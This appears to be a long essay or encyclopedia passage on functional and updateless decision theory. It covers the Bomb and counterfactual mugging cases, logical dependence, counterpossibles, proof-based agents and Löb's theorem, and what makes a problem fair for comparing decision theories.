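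MacAskill uses the case to support a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain which state of the world she is in and how much utility each act will bring, she should choose the act that brings the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this principle, since expected utility isn't needed when there is no uncertainty. He answers the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything by saying that an agent is certain of whatever counts as part of her evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

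The principle rules out much more than taking the bomb. In the transparent Newcomb problem, it requires an agent who sees two full boxes to take both. It also forbids paying the driver, paying the counterfactual mugger and refusing the blackmailer once the program is running. Bomb is therefore an extreme example of how UDT agents generally act. A defender of UDT can use these cases against the principle, because people known to follow it usually die in Parfit's desert. But the hitchhiker who pays loses only $1,000 and is alive, so one can admire her and still think that taking the bomb is a terrible mistake.

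Demski replied, also in a comment on the essay, that MacAskill judges the policy by its worst result. Agents who would take Left have odds of a trillion trillion to one in favor of saving $100. Demski compares one who meets a bomb to a gambler who took an excellent bet and lost. He thinks that whoever poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite process that puts agents into it, and that we should score the agents over everything that might happen to them in that process. On this measure, the fatal outcome has a weight of only one in a trillion trillion.

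Gambling differs from this case in an important way, because a gambler who has lost can't take back her stake, while the agent in front of the bomb hasn't lost anything yet and can still live by paying $100. Demski can answer that anyone who would withdraw at this point was never going to be offered the favourable odds, because the predictor would have foreseen it. That is true of the odds she had before the prediction, but he and MacAskill disagree about whether those odds should still guide her now.

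Demski also puts his position in terms of game trees, which show every choice an agent might face and every chance event. Game theorists often require a strategy to be the best one from every point in the tree onwards, even points the agent is very unlikely to reach. A UDT agent instead chooses the strategy that is best for the tree as a whole. Demski thinks this makes UDT's sense of "optimal" precise, at least for problems with one player. He can also defend taking the bomb without a theory of impossible conditionals, because he only needs a tree that includes the predictor's error rate.

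Dai himself concedes more to MacAskill. If the simulation is conscious and sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she is selfish and cares only about whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because the simulation ends as soon as she makes it. If she is real, taking Left kills her. So she should take Right. Dai says that UDT can't give this answer, because a UDT agent's utilities attach to whole histories of the world and not to a particular person's place in one. In effect, UDT requires an agent to be altruistic towards her copies. He thinks this is harmless in a theory for AI systems, which we have no reason to build with selfish values, but a problem in a theory for people.

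Another commenter objected that even a selfish person, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking Left. Dai agreed, but said she could still reply that she hadn't bound herself. He didn't know how to answer her. A further reply is that an accurate predictor may not need a conscious simulation, in which case the agent knows she isn't a simulation.

Some sympathisers give up the claim that taking the bomb is rational and defend it as a way of keeping faith with one's earlier self. Everyone agrees that binding oneself before a prediction is beneficial. A person can therefore resolve now to always do whatever it would have been best to commit to beforehand. If she later encounters the bomb, she takes it knowing that it is bad for her, like someone keeping a difficult promise. This makes the act easier to understand and requires no belief that she can influence the past. But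 a causal theorist can accept all of this, including the resolution, and still call the act irrational. The defence also gives people who never made such a resolution no reason to take the bomb, and it is doubtful whether anyone could make one firm enough to keep when faced with a live bomb.

### Which prior to use

All these results depend on the beliefs by which the agent scores her policies. In counterfactual mugging, the prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 because the coin is fair. If *h* is the prior probability of heads, paying is the better policy when

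(1 − *h*) × $10,000 > *h* × $100,

which means *h* < 99.01%. Someone whose prior made heads more likely than that would refuse.

Most people would agree on the prior for a coin flip, but it is much less clear what the prior should be when the predictor uses a fact about the world. Suppose the predictor asks an agent for $100 and explains that if Atlantis had existed, the predictor would have given $10,000 to anyone it expected to pay in a world without Atlantis. A UDT agent pays if her prior gave the existence of Atlantis a probability above about 1%. She may have thought this quite likely as a child. If her childhood beliefs are her prior, she must pay now, even though she knows that Atlantis never existed.

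She could avoid this by using a more recent prior, but that prior would already include everything she had learned by then, so choosing it amounts to updating up to that date. If she moves the date forward to the present, she updates on everything and refuses to pay the mugger, like a CDT or EDT agent. UDT therefore yields a definite recommendation only once we fix how far back to go, and humans have no obvious starting point at which they had a complete set of beliefs but had not yet learned anything. Demski's answer is to use the prior that defines the decision problem. This works for puzzles because their authors state the probabilities, but real situations have no stated probabilities to use.

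Choosing a policy is harder when the uncertainty is about a mathematical fact. The predictor might replace the coin with a distant digit of π and ask for $100 if the digit is even. An agent who can't calculate the digit may consider even and odd equally likely and decide to pay, but one who has calculated it knows that the other result was never possible. To treat the digit like a coin, she would have to choose as if she were uncertain about arithmetic she has already done, and it is hard to say which parts of arithmetic she should pretend not to know.

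In a 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure his own theory was on the right track. One problem he listed, which he had already raised about Bomb, is that people seem to care specially about themselves while UDT assumes they don't. Another is how to extend updatelessness to logical and mathematical facts. He suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if FDT's proponents had presented this line of work as a set of new puzzles rather than a clear advance.

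## How a prediction can depend on the agent's choice without being caused by it

FDT and UDT agents rely on logical dependence, which holds between two outputs of the same computation. To use it, an agent has to know where it holds and what would follow from a choice she doesn't make. Nobody has a general method for working out either, and most of the technical objections to both theories start from this lack of a method.

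### Calculators in Paris and Tokyo

Suppose the two calculators working out 6,288 + 1,048 are in Paris and Tokyo. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the match between their answers with two more familiar relations. If a scribe in Paris copies what her calculator displays, her note depends causally on the display. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one in Paris.

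The matching answers fit neither description. Tampering with the display in Paris would change nothing in Tokyo, but the displays agree because both depend on what the sum is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on that function. Their term also covers causal dependence, so the scribe's note subjunctively depends on her calculator too.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators can agree without a shared history to explain it. Calculators on Earth do share much of their history, and a sceptic may suspect that this is the common cause of their agreement. However, aliens on the other side of the universe could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree with ours. The example makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show that an agent should treat such a match as something her choice controls,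 and a causal theorist will say that she should not.

The match doesn't have to be perfect. An observer may misread one display, or a cosmic ray may disturb a circuit, but one answer is still good evidence of the other. Similarly, if a predictor's model of the agent contains errors, its forecast still depends on her decision function, though less closely.

### Supposing that a function returns something else

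An FDT agent compares different outputs of her decision function, but a deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If the function returns "one-box", then "my function returns 'two-box'" is false in every possible world, just as "6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159" is. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and they don't agree on how to evaluate one.

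Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way around this, but it doesn't work. An agent could ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor modelled the function she actually has, so if she imagines only her own function changing, the forecast stays the same and she takes both boxes. To make the forecast change too, she has to imagine the predictor forecasting as if her actual function behaved like the other one, which again means supposing something impossible.

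They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. An FDT agent only needs to know how things such as a forecast would differ if her function returned something else, which is a narrower task than reasoning about every impossibility. The comparison with mathematicians is limited, however, because they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an agent may be able to work out what she will do. Once mathematicians have proved a theorem, they have little reason to suppose it false except to derive a contradiction.

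FDT's formula takes a graph of the dependences as given, so it doesn't answer the question. CDT also needs a graph, but Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Nobody has done the same for logical dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty by noting that an agent drawing the graph would have to recognise her own algorithm in an opponent even if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it.

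Demski suggested in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that some of this structure might be easy to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact copy of itself sees that the copy's moves always match its own. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers. But Demski admits that a robot which learned logical dependences this way would be doing so by accident, by misapplying causal methods.

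### Agents that search for proofs

Another approach replaces the graph with mathematical proof. Soares and Fallenstein describe the agent as a program, A, and its surroundings as a second program, E, which contains A and returns an outcome. A dependence then becomes a theorem of the form "if A returns this policy, E returns that outcome". Their agent decides as follows:

1. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst.
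2. Starting with the best outcome, it checks for each policy whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the policy leads to that outcome.
3. It selects the first policy for which a proof exists.
4. If no policy has a proof for that outcome, it moves to the next one. If it runs out of outcomes, it selects whichever policy comes first in the alphabet.

They apply this to a variant of the stock-market blackmail case in which the researcher predicts the AI from its original source code. The AI loses nothing if no threat comes, $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses after a threat. It first looks for a policy under which it loses nothing. A policy of paying fails because the researcher would then threaten it. If its policy is to refuse, the researcher's copy of the code also refuses and she releases no virus, so the AI chooses to refuse.

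The AI didn't need to be told where its copies were, because any proof about the outcome has to take them into account, however well they are disguised. No program can carry out the method in full, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy. The method also gives no guidance when the outcome depends on chance, since arithmetic then can't prove that any policy leads to a particular outcome.

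### How a valid proof can lead an agent to take $5

A less obvious problem comes from the meaning of "if". In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that can prove it won't take an action can therefore prove any claim about what would happen if it did.

Consider an agent that may take $5 or $10. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks like a sensible design, but now let S be the statement:

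If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

The agent knows its own code, so it can reason about S like this:

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for me to find.
2. I will find it. Since $5 is more than $0, I will take the $5.
3. I will then get $5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. I won't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, like any "if" statement whose first part is false.
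5. Therefore, if S has such a proof, S is true.

The conclusion says only what would follow if a proof of S existed, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S. A version of the theorem covers searches of limited length, provided the limit is high enough. The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

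Every step of this agent's proof is valid, and S is true because the agent never takes the $10. Researchers still call such a proof spurious because it is useless for deciding what to do.

The algorithm that Soares and Fallenstein describe avoids the trap when an agent applies it to itself. The agent starts with the best outcome, $10, and may first look for a proof that taking the $5 leads to it. If such a proof existed, the agent would take the $5 and get only $5, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Assuming that the axioms of arithmetic prove only truths, no such proof exists. The agent then looks for a proof that taking the $10 leads to $10, finds the obvious one and takes the $10.

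A programmer can protect the simpler agent with an extra rule: if it ever proves that it won't take an act, it must immediately take that act. Taking the $10 yields $10 according to the problem description but $0 according to S, so together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. Any proof of S can therefore be extended slightly into a proof that the agent won't take the $10, and when the agent finds that proof, it takes the $10. The search for such proofs only has to run a little longer than the main search.

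Both repairs depend on the agent reasoning about its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein also apply their algorithm to a program that always returns "Low", worth 1, although it could have returned "Med", worth 2, or "High", worth 3. Arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return "Med", so it also proves that returning "Med" would have earned 3. If the algorithm checks "Med" before "High", it recommends "Med". Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program could have done, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent. So the algorithm gives an agent good advice about itself without correctly describing what would have happened otherwise.

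### When the agent can compute the prediction

Proof-based agents can also lose without any spurious proof, in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor has less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's program to the end, but it can reason about the program in general terms. The agent can run the predictor's entire calculation. *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the problem, begins with one by the contributor cousin_it.

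Suppose the agent starts by working out what the predictor did. If it finds that the predictor filled box B, it can prove that taking only box B yields $1,000,000 and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If it finds that the predictor left box B empty, it can prove that taking only box B yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000. It takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can work this out from the agent's general design, without following every step, and leaves box B empty. The agent therefore computes that box B is empty, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

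An agent too weak to reproduce the predictor's calculation could do better. It might be able to prove only that the prediction will match its choice, and it would then take one box and get a million.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which extra computing power is similarly harmful. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, so he writes 9 and trusts the agent to predict this and adjust. The agent simulates him, foresees the 9 and writes 1, which is its best reply. The human wins $9 and the agent wins only $1, even though the agent is the better predictor.

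In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent learns what is in box B by looking, while here it learns this by calculating. A UDT agent handles the first case by choosing a policy before it looks, and it could handle the second with the policy "take one box, whatever my calculation shows". But to compare policies fairly, it would have to consider both results of the calculation possible, and a proof-based agent has no earlier beliefs about arithmetic to return to. The counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π raises the same difficulty.

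### Probabilities for mathematical claims

An agent that could be uncertain about arithmetic might avoid both problems. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revising those probabilities as the computation continues. An agent using this method can treat a distant digit of π as equally likely to be odd or even until it calculates the digit.

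This helps answer one of Schwarz's objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An agent who supposes that FDT returns something it doesn't presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, some of which imply that the supposition is false. Her revised beliefs are then not probabilities in the usual sense, because she is certain of some statements but not of what they imply. Demski replied to a similar point from MacAskill that logical induction keeps many of the virtues of probability without requiring certainty about everything that known facts imply.

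Demski also wrote that researchers have so far used logical induction only to define a kind of evidential conditional. It gives an agent's expectations given that its function returns a certain act, not what would happen if the function returned that act. An agent that uses this conditional resembles an FDT agent in some problems but not all.

Conditioning also brings back the problem of choosing between $5 and $10. If the agent is practically certain that it will take the $5, it calculates what to expect from taking the $10 by dividing one tiny probability by another, and the result can be almost anything. A programmer could make the agent occasionally act at random so that it learns what the $10 is worth, but random acts can mislead it. Suppose an agent usually takes both boxes, and the predictor forecasts only its deliberate choices. Whenever the agent takes one box at random, it finds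 that box empty and learns that one-boxing pays nothing.

LessWrong lists several later proposals for "agent simulates predictor", including Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Selecting a policy helps if the agent does so early enough. After only a little calculation, it might understand that the prediction depends on its policy but not yet know the prediction. It could then commit to taking one box whatever it later learns. If it commits too soon, it won't understand the problem well enough to choose a good policy, but if it waits too long, it will already have computed the prediction. We have no general rule for finding the right moment, which might not exist if the predictor is simple enough.

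### Schwarz's objections to counterpossibles

Even with suitable probabilities, FDT still needs an account of what would be different if the function returned another act. Schwarz points out that mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, where they accept whatever follows. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. MacAskill makes a related point about the closest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines that this world has no atoms or electrons and that nothing in it has any value.

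An FDT agent avoids this reasoning because, when she sets F to another act, she recalculates only what her graph places downstream of F and keeps the rest of arithmetic fixed. This prevents the absurd conclusions, but only because someone drew the graph to prevent them. The objection is then that FDT needs a reason to draw the graph that way, and its proponents admit that they have no general one.

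Schwarz also asks what else changes when we suppose that FDT recommends a different act. Say that FDT actually recommends B in one problem and B′ in another. If it had recommended A in the first, would it still have recommended B′ in the second? If not, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in an unrelated problem.

He suggests a less troublesome supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Such agents are possible, so the supposition doesn't violate any law of logic. It works well when the predictor has studied the agent, because the predictor would have seen different evidence if the agent had been a different kind of person. It works less well in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because supposing that the agent is a different kind of person doesn't determine whether her twin would be too.

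Schwarz also rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, made in reply to the dominance argument, that causal theorists imagine impossible things too. When a causal theorist considers what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function also returned "one-box". He holds the prediction fixed, but this scenario is possible because an ordinary predictor can be wrong.

Demski defends FDT by arguing that every theory ultimately faces the same problem. If mathematics can describe the physical world completely, then supposing a different physical event also means supposing a different mathematical fact. EDT also has trouble whenever an agent can prove what it will do. Another commenter objected that a mathematical description of a physical system still has causal alternatives, because one can change the system's state at a certain moment and use the same equations to calculate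 what comes next. This seems right, and it gives CDT a well-defined calculation of a kind that FDT lacks. Demski himself said the difficulty was so serious that it would seem damning if another approach could avoid it.

### Which function a machine computes

MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that is like ours except that it shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator computes the sum and returns its negative. If the sign means "positive" there, it runs the same algorithm as ours. The physical process is identical in both cases, so which algorithm the calculator runs depends on how people interpret the symbols.

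The same ambiguity would affect a predictor's simulation of an agent. Whether the simulation runs her algorithm would depend on how we interpret it, and FDT tells her to take one box if it does and both if it doesn't. Looser standards for running the same algorithm create the opposite problem, because they can include unrelated systems. If part of the US economy happened to match the steps of FDT, then supposing that FDT had a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too, even though the economy has nothing to do with the choice.

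Demski accepted that this is a big challenge and that a successful theory must not make the economy depend on FDT. But he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which organisms suffer. He also compared logical dependence to probability. People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief already allow that one situation can have more than one reasonable description, and an agent's dependence graph could be subjective in the same way. He conceded that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

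A newer reply avoids asking whether two algorithms are the same. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, asks only whether we can relabel one system's inputs and outputs so that it matches the other. Let *h* be a reversible relabelling. Two functions *f* and *g* are isomorphic if

*h*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*h*(*x*)) for every input *x* covered by the relabelling.

For MacAskill's calculators, *h* leaves the sums unchanged and reverses the sign of each answer. The calculators match after this relabelling, whatever people in the foreign country mean by a minus sign.

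An agent following this pragmatic version of FDT starts with the act that CDT recommends, then looks for likely isomorphisms between its own decision process and other things in the world. For each one, it works out which act would be best if its choice also set the output of the matching process, and assigns that scenario the probability that the isomorphism is real. It chooses the best act it finds this way if that act is worth more than CDT's, and otherwise follows CDT. A link to the US economy would count only if the agent could understand and exploit it, and nobody has found such a link.

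This handles the calculator example well, but it doesn't resolve the problem of counterpossibles as fully as the post claims. An isomorphism is a pattern in what two functions actually return. The agent must also assume that the other process would still have matched if the agent had chosen differently. Matching alone doesn't establish this, because a gene that nearly always accompanies two-boxing also matches what people do, and choosing differently wouldn't change whether someone has the gene.

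*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes randomised trials to distinguish a predictor who models people's reasoning from one who reads a gene. A trial would be informative only if it changed how people decide before the forecast, perhaps by persuading a random half of them to take one box. The first predictor would then forecast differently for that half, but the second would not. This is ordinary evidence that a forecast responds to people's decisions, and it doesn't require a theory of impossible worlds. However, it can't establish a dependence between two minds that never had any contact, as with the calculators on opposite sides of the universe.

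### Between reading a trait and modelling a mind

MacAskill also objects that FDT gives sharply different advice in cases that hardly differ. Suppose a physical condition, like the smoking lesion, inclines people to take one box and also mechanically puts money in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that a person instead checks for the condition and puts money in the box if it shows that the agent will take one. MacAskill expects FDT's proponents to recommend one-boxing here, since somebody is now making a prediction, but he can't see why it should matter that the causal route includes a person. Similarly, if the condition becomes gradually more complicated until it amounts to a simulation of the agent, a tiny physical change at some point would reverse FDT's advice.

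Demski answered that any theory based on expected utility has such reversals, since a tiny change can reverse the ranking of two acts worth 0.999 and 1. This reply is complete only if the values change gradually. MacAskill could accept a sudden switch between two acts of nearly equal value and still object to a theory on which the value of one-boxing jumps by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such jumps will occur if each arrow in FDT's graph is either present or absent, with no degrees in between.

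Weighting the dependence by its probability removes them. Let *q* be the probability that the forecast comes from a perfect model of the agent. Otherwise, the box is full with some probability *p*, whatever she would choose. Then

one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × *p* × $1,000,000

two-boxing is worth $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × *p* × $1,000,000.

The terms containing *p* cancel, so one-boxing is better when *q* is more than 0.1%. The values of both acts change smoothly as *q* rises and are equal at this threshold, where the advice changes. Sjölander's comparison of EDT and CDT has the same threshold, but there it applies to how much a change of theory would alter the forecast.

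This calculation compares the two acts on the same assumptions. Taken literally, the rule in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* instead compares the plan of one-boxing with the value that CDT gives to two-boxing. An agent that trusts the predictor and expects to take one box is nearly sure that the opaque box is full. CDT then values two-boxing at about $1,001,000, more than the $1,000,000 from one-boxing, so the agent switches. Once it expects to two-box, it should expect the opaque box to be empty, and one-boxing looks better again, so it wavers like the man in Damascus. Evaluating both acts under the same probabilities fixes this but changes the rule.

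The post accepts that the advice can switch more than once as predictors become more sophisticated. If the predictor goes only by a gene or by nationality, the agent should take both boxes. She should usually still take both if the predictor is a perceptive human, whose prediction responds to how she decides but not accurately enough to justify taking one. If the predictor simulates her, she should take one box. But if she can tell whether she is in the simulation, her best policy is to take one box when simulated and both when real.

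MacAskill thinks that two-boxing at the lower end of this range undermines the motivation for FDT. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or might paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour to tempt her into taking it. Most realistic predictors work like this, and FDT seems to recommend two-boxing against them. He doubts that the intuition for one-boxing ever depended on whether the predictor runs a simulation. Neal also distinguishes predictors that use statistics from those that simulate.

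How serious this is depends on why someone favoured one-boxing. If they favoured it because one-boxers are richer on average, FDT gives the wrong answer, since the Scots are richer too. If they favoured it because people gain by becoming one-boxers, nationality is like age in Sjölander's example, and an English agent would gain nothing by learning to take one box. Demski takes the second view and doesn't think an agent must take one box whenever its choice is evidence of the prediction. But he sympathises with the worry that FDT agents take both boxes too often.

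MacAskill also describes a predictor who knows how the agent acted on earlier occasions. This case is less clear than the one based on nationality, because the agent's earlier choices also came from her decision function. If she faced the same problem then and decides in the same way now, those choices plausibly depend on the function whose output she is choosing, even though the predictor has no model of her mind.

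### What FDT advises when the likeness is partial

FDT gives a definite recommendation for dealing with an opponent who imperfectly resembles the agent if we know how the resemblance arises. Soares and Fallenstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent randomly makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice 20% of the time. The opponent's choice depends partly on the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent cooperates, as it does in Topper's example, which has the same match rate.

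The rate at which two players' choices match does not by itself determine what FDT recommends. Suppose the opponent ignores the agent and cooperates 80% of the time. If she always cooperates, their choices also match 80% of the time. But if she defected, the opponent would still cooperate 80% of the time. With Topper's payoffs, she would average 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, compared with 5.8 for cooperating, so FDT recommends defecting. The two opponents would produce identical records against someone who always cooperates, so she could tell which one she faces only by knowing how they choose.

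Often the similarity has no single source. People raised in the same culture may reason alike in some respects and differently in others, without copying or modeling one another. Demski gives the example of a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. He suggests that if the Scot had been going to take one box, the other readers might well have done so too.

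Whether this matters depends on the predictor. Suppose she forecasts that the Scot will do whatever most Scots do, and 70% of Scots take both boxes, including everyone who read the tale. These readers make up 10% of Scots. If they all took one box instead, 60% of Scots would still take both, so the forecast would not change and FDT recommends two-boxing. If only 55% of Scots took both boxes to begin with, the readers' switch would reduce that to 45% and reverse the forecast, so FDT would recommend one-boxing. But to do this calculation, the Scot has to know how many other people's choices would have changed along with his own, and FDT has no general method for finding that out.

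## Which problems can fairly compare decision theories

The argument from winning counts only problems that don't penalise people simply for following a particular theory. It needs some such restriction because for every decision theory there is a problem in which its followers lose. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT agents would get nothing from the mind reader who pays only followers of EDT, or from one who pays $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They also accept that no theory can outperform all the others in every setting.

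They illustrate this with a rule that picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule does poorly in most problems, but its followers do best if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the agents who use it and punishes everyone else. Nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational, and causal theorists say the wealth of one-boxers likewise doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we already know from other problems that alphabetical choice is foolish, but whether one-boxing is rational is still in dispute. Newcomb's predictor also differs from the alphabet predictor in responding only to what an agent decides, not to how she decides it.

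An unrestricted comparison can establish little, as a theorem about idealised AI agents shows. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Even a policy of never doing anything qualifies, since some environments reward idleness. One could also compare policies by their weighted average performance across environments, but Leike and Hutter found that a well-known measure of this type is entirely subjective, because the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of reference computer. FDT's proponents instead limit the comparison to certain problems.

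### Accurate beliefs and payoffs for behaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT across fair problems, and that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival. They describe their definition of fairness as informal and admit that their claim depends on finding a satisfactory version of it.

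The condition on beliefs excludes losses that come from misinformation. If an FDT agent wrongly thinks that Newcomb's predictor bases its prediction on eye colour, she will take both boxes and probably find box B empty. That loss is due to her false belief rather than her theory. Accurate beliefs only require probabilities that are right given what she can know, since an agent who knew what was in box B would face a different problem. For an FDT agent, accurate beliefs include correct beliefs about what depends on her decision function.

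One way to test the condition on payoffs is to replace the agent with someone who would behave identically for different reasons. If the payoffs change, the problem is unfair. Newcomb's problem passes, because the predictor fills the box for anyone who will predictably take it alone, whether she follows FDT, EDT or no decision theory at all. The alphabet problem fails, because someone who made the same choices for other reasons would lose the reward. The mind reader who pays two-boxers also breaks the condition, because the payment depends on behaviour in a different problem.

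The condition also has to allow for luck. Termites affect the losses in XOR blackmail, and the lesion largely determines whether a smoker dies. These problems can still be fair if followers of every theory are equally likely to have termites or the lesion.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that "depends on" is ambiguous. Causal theorists will say Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because its outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends on" means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT, and evidentialists will call that the right standard. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents achieve more in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks it is "tailored to FDT".

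The replacement test partly answers him, because it doesn't mention causes, evidence or decision functions. But passing it shows only that a problem doesn't discriminate between agents who behave alike. A causal theorist can agree that Newcomb's problem passes and still say, as Wells does, that comparing earnings is informative only if everyone had the same opportunities.

### Which observations count

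"Behaviour in the problem" could mean only what the agent does after seeing what she actually sees, or it could also include what she would have done after seeing something else. In *Updateless decision theories*, Yudkowsky (2016) counts a problem as fair for a version of timeless decision theory that updates on observations if the payoff depends only on the first kind of behaviour. For updateless theories, the payoff in a fair problem may depend on both kinds.

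Counterfactual mugging is fair only in the wider sense, because the payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads. Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem are fair only in this sense too.

| What payoffs may depend on | Example | Theory suited to the class |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of the act alone | Studying for an exam | CDT |
| The act and predictions of it, given the observation made | Newcomb's problem | Timeless decision theory |
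| The agent's acts given any observation | Counterfactual mugging | UDT |
| The theory the agent follows | The alphabet problem | None |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. A defender of CDT, timeless decision theory or UDT can therefore pick a class of problems that suits her theory, and will be tempted to call those problems the fair ones. For example, Sjölander's theorem that CDT scores at least as well as EDT assumes that a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to.

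The wide class also makes it harder to separate one problem from another, because a policy covers every observation, including those that tell the agent which problem she is in. Suppose an agent will meet both Newcomb's predictor and the mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to people he expects to take both boxes. Each is right 99% of the time. With a policy of taking one box, she averages $990,000 from the boxes and $10,000 from the mind reader, a total of $1,000,000. With a policy of taking both, she averages $11,000 from the boxes and $990,000 from the mind reader, a total of $1,001,000.

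A UDT agent who knew all this in advance would take both boxes. If we treat the two encounters as a single problem, it is fair in the wide sense and no one does better than her. If we treat them as separate problems, the mind reader's problem is unfair, and an agent who takes one box because she considers only Newcomb's problem ends up $1,000 poorer. So the phrase "in the problem at hand" is clear only once we decide what counts as one problem.

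### Whether UDT's success is a discovery

UDT suits the wide class for a simple reason. In these problems, an agent's average payoff depends only on her policy. Let V(*f*) be the average payoff of policy *f*. A UDT agent with accurate beliefs selects a policy *f*\* such that

V(*f*\*) ≥ V(*f*) for every policy *f*.

Whatever theory a rival follows, her actions across all situations amount to some policy *g*. Since V(*g*) cannot exceed V(*f*\*), she cannot do better on average. Soares and Fallenstein make the same argument in words, noting that an agent who selects a policy can always act as if she had conditioned on her observations, but the reverse isn't always true.

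This success follows from the definitions. In this class of problems, payoffs depend on the agent's policy, and UDT tells the agent to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. CDT has a similar guarantee by its own standard. If we keep the contents of the boxes fixed and vary only the act, nobody with the same information can expect more than a CDT agent with correct beliefs. UDT's guarantee therefore won't persuade anyone who, like MacAskill in the Bomb case, refuses to judge policies by an average that includes situations the agent knows she isn't in.

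CDT and EDT agents can fail to carry out the best policy even when they know the value of every policy. This is less trivial, because in most everyday problems an agent who always chooses the best available act also carries out the best policy. The argument also assumes that the agent can work out what each policy would earn. That assumption is substantive, because when the payoff depends on another computation that resembles her own, she needs a general account of logical dependence, which nobody has.

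### The game that punishes a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a difficulty for their definition. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. Yet the game passes the replacement test, because everyone who takes the same action gets the same payoff.

Newcomb's problem has a version with the same flaw. The predictor simulates an FDT agent, whoever the player is, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes one box. An FDT player knows that the simulation will match her, so she takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both and gets $1,001,000. If box A held $900,000, the CDT player would get $1,900,000 and the FDT player would still get $1,000,000.

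Randomising doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are ten numbered boxes and each player may take one. The predictor calculates how likely a simulated FDT agent is to take each box, then puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, with ties going to the lowest-numbered box. An FDT player has at most a 10% chance of winning, which she gets by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes are then tied, so the prize is in box 1, and a CDT player who works this out takes it.

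Yudkowsky and Soares consider the copy-punishing game intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They propose comparing her result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts like a CDT agent. This works well for the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor simulates an FDT agent. If the predictor simulates each player's own theory instead, the problem becomes the ordinary one, in which the FDT player does better. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general, principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, and that a match might not always exist.

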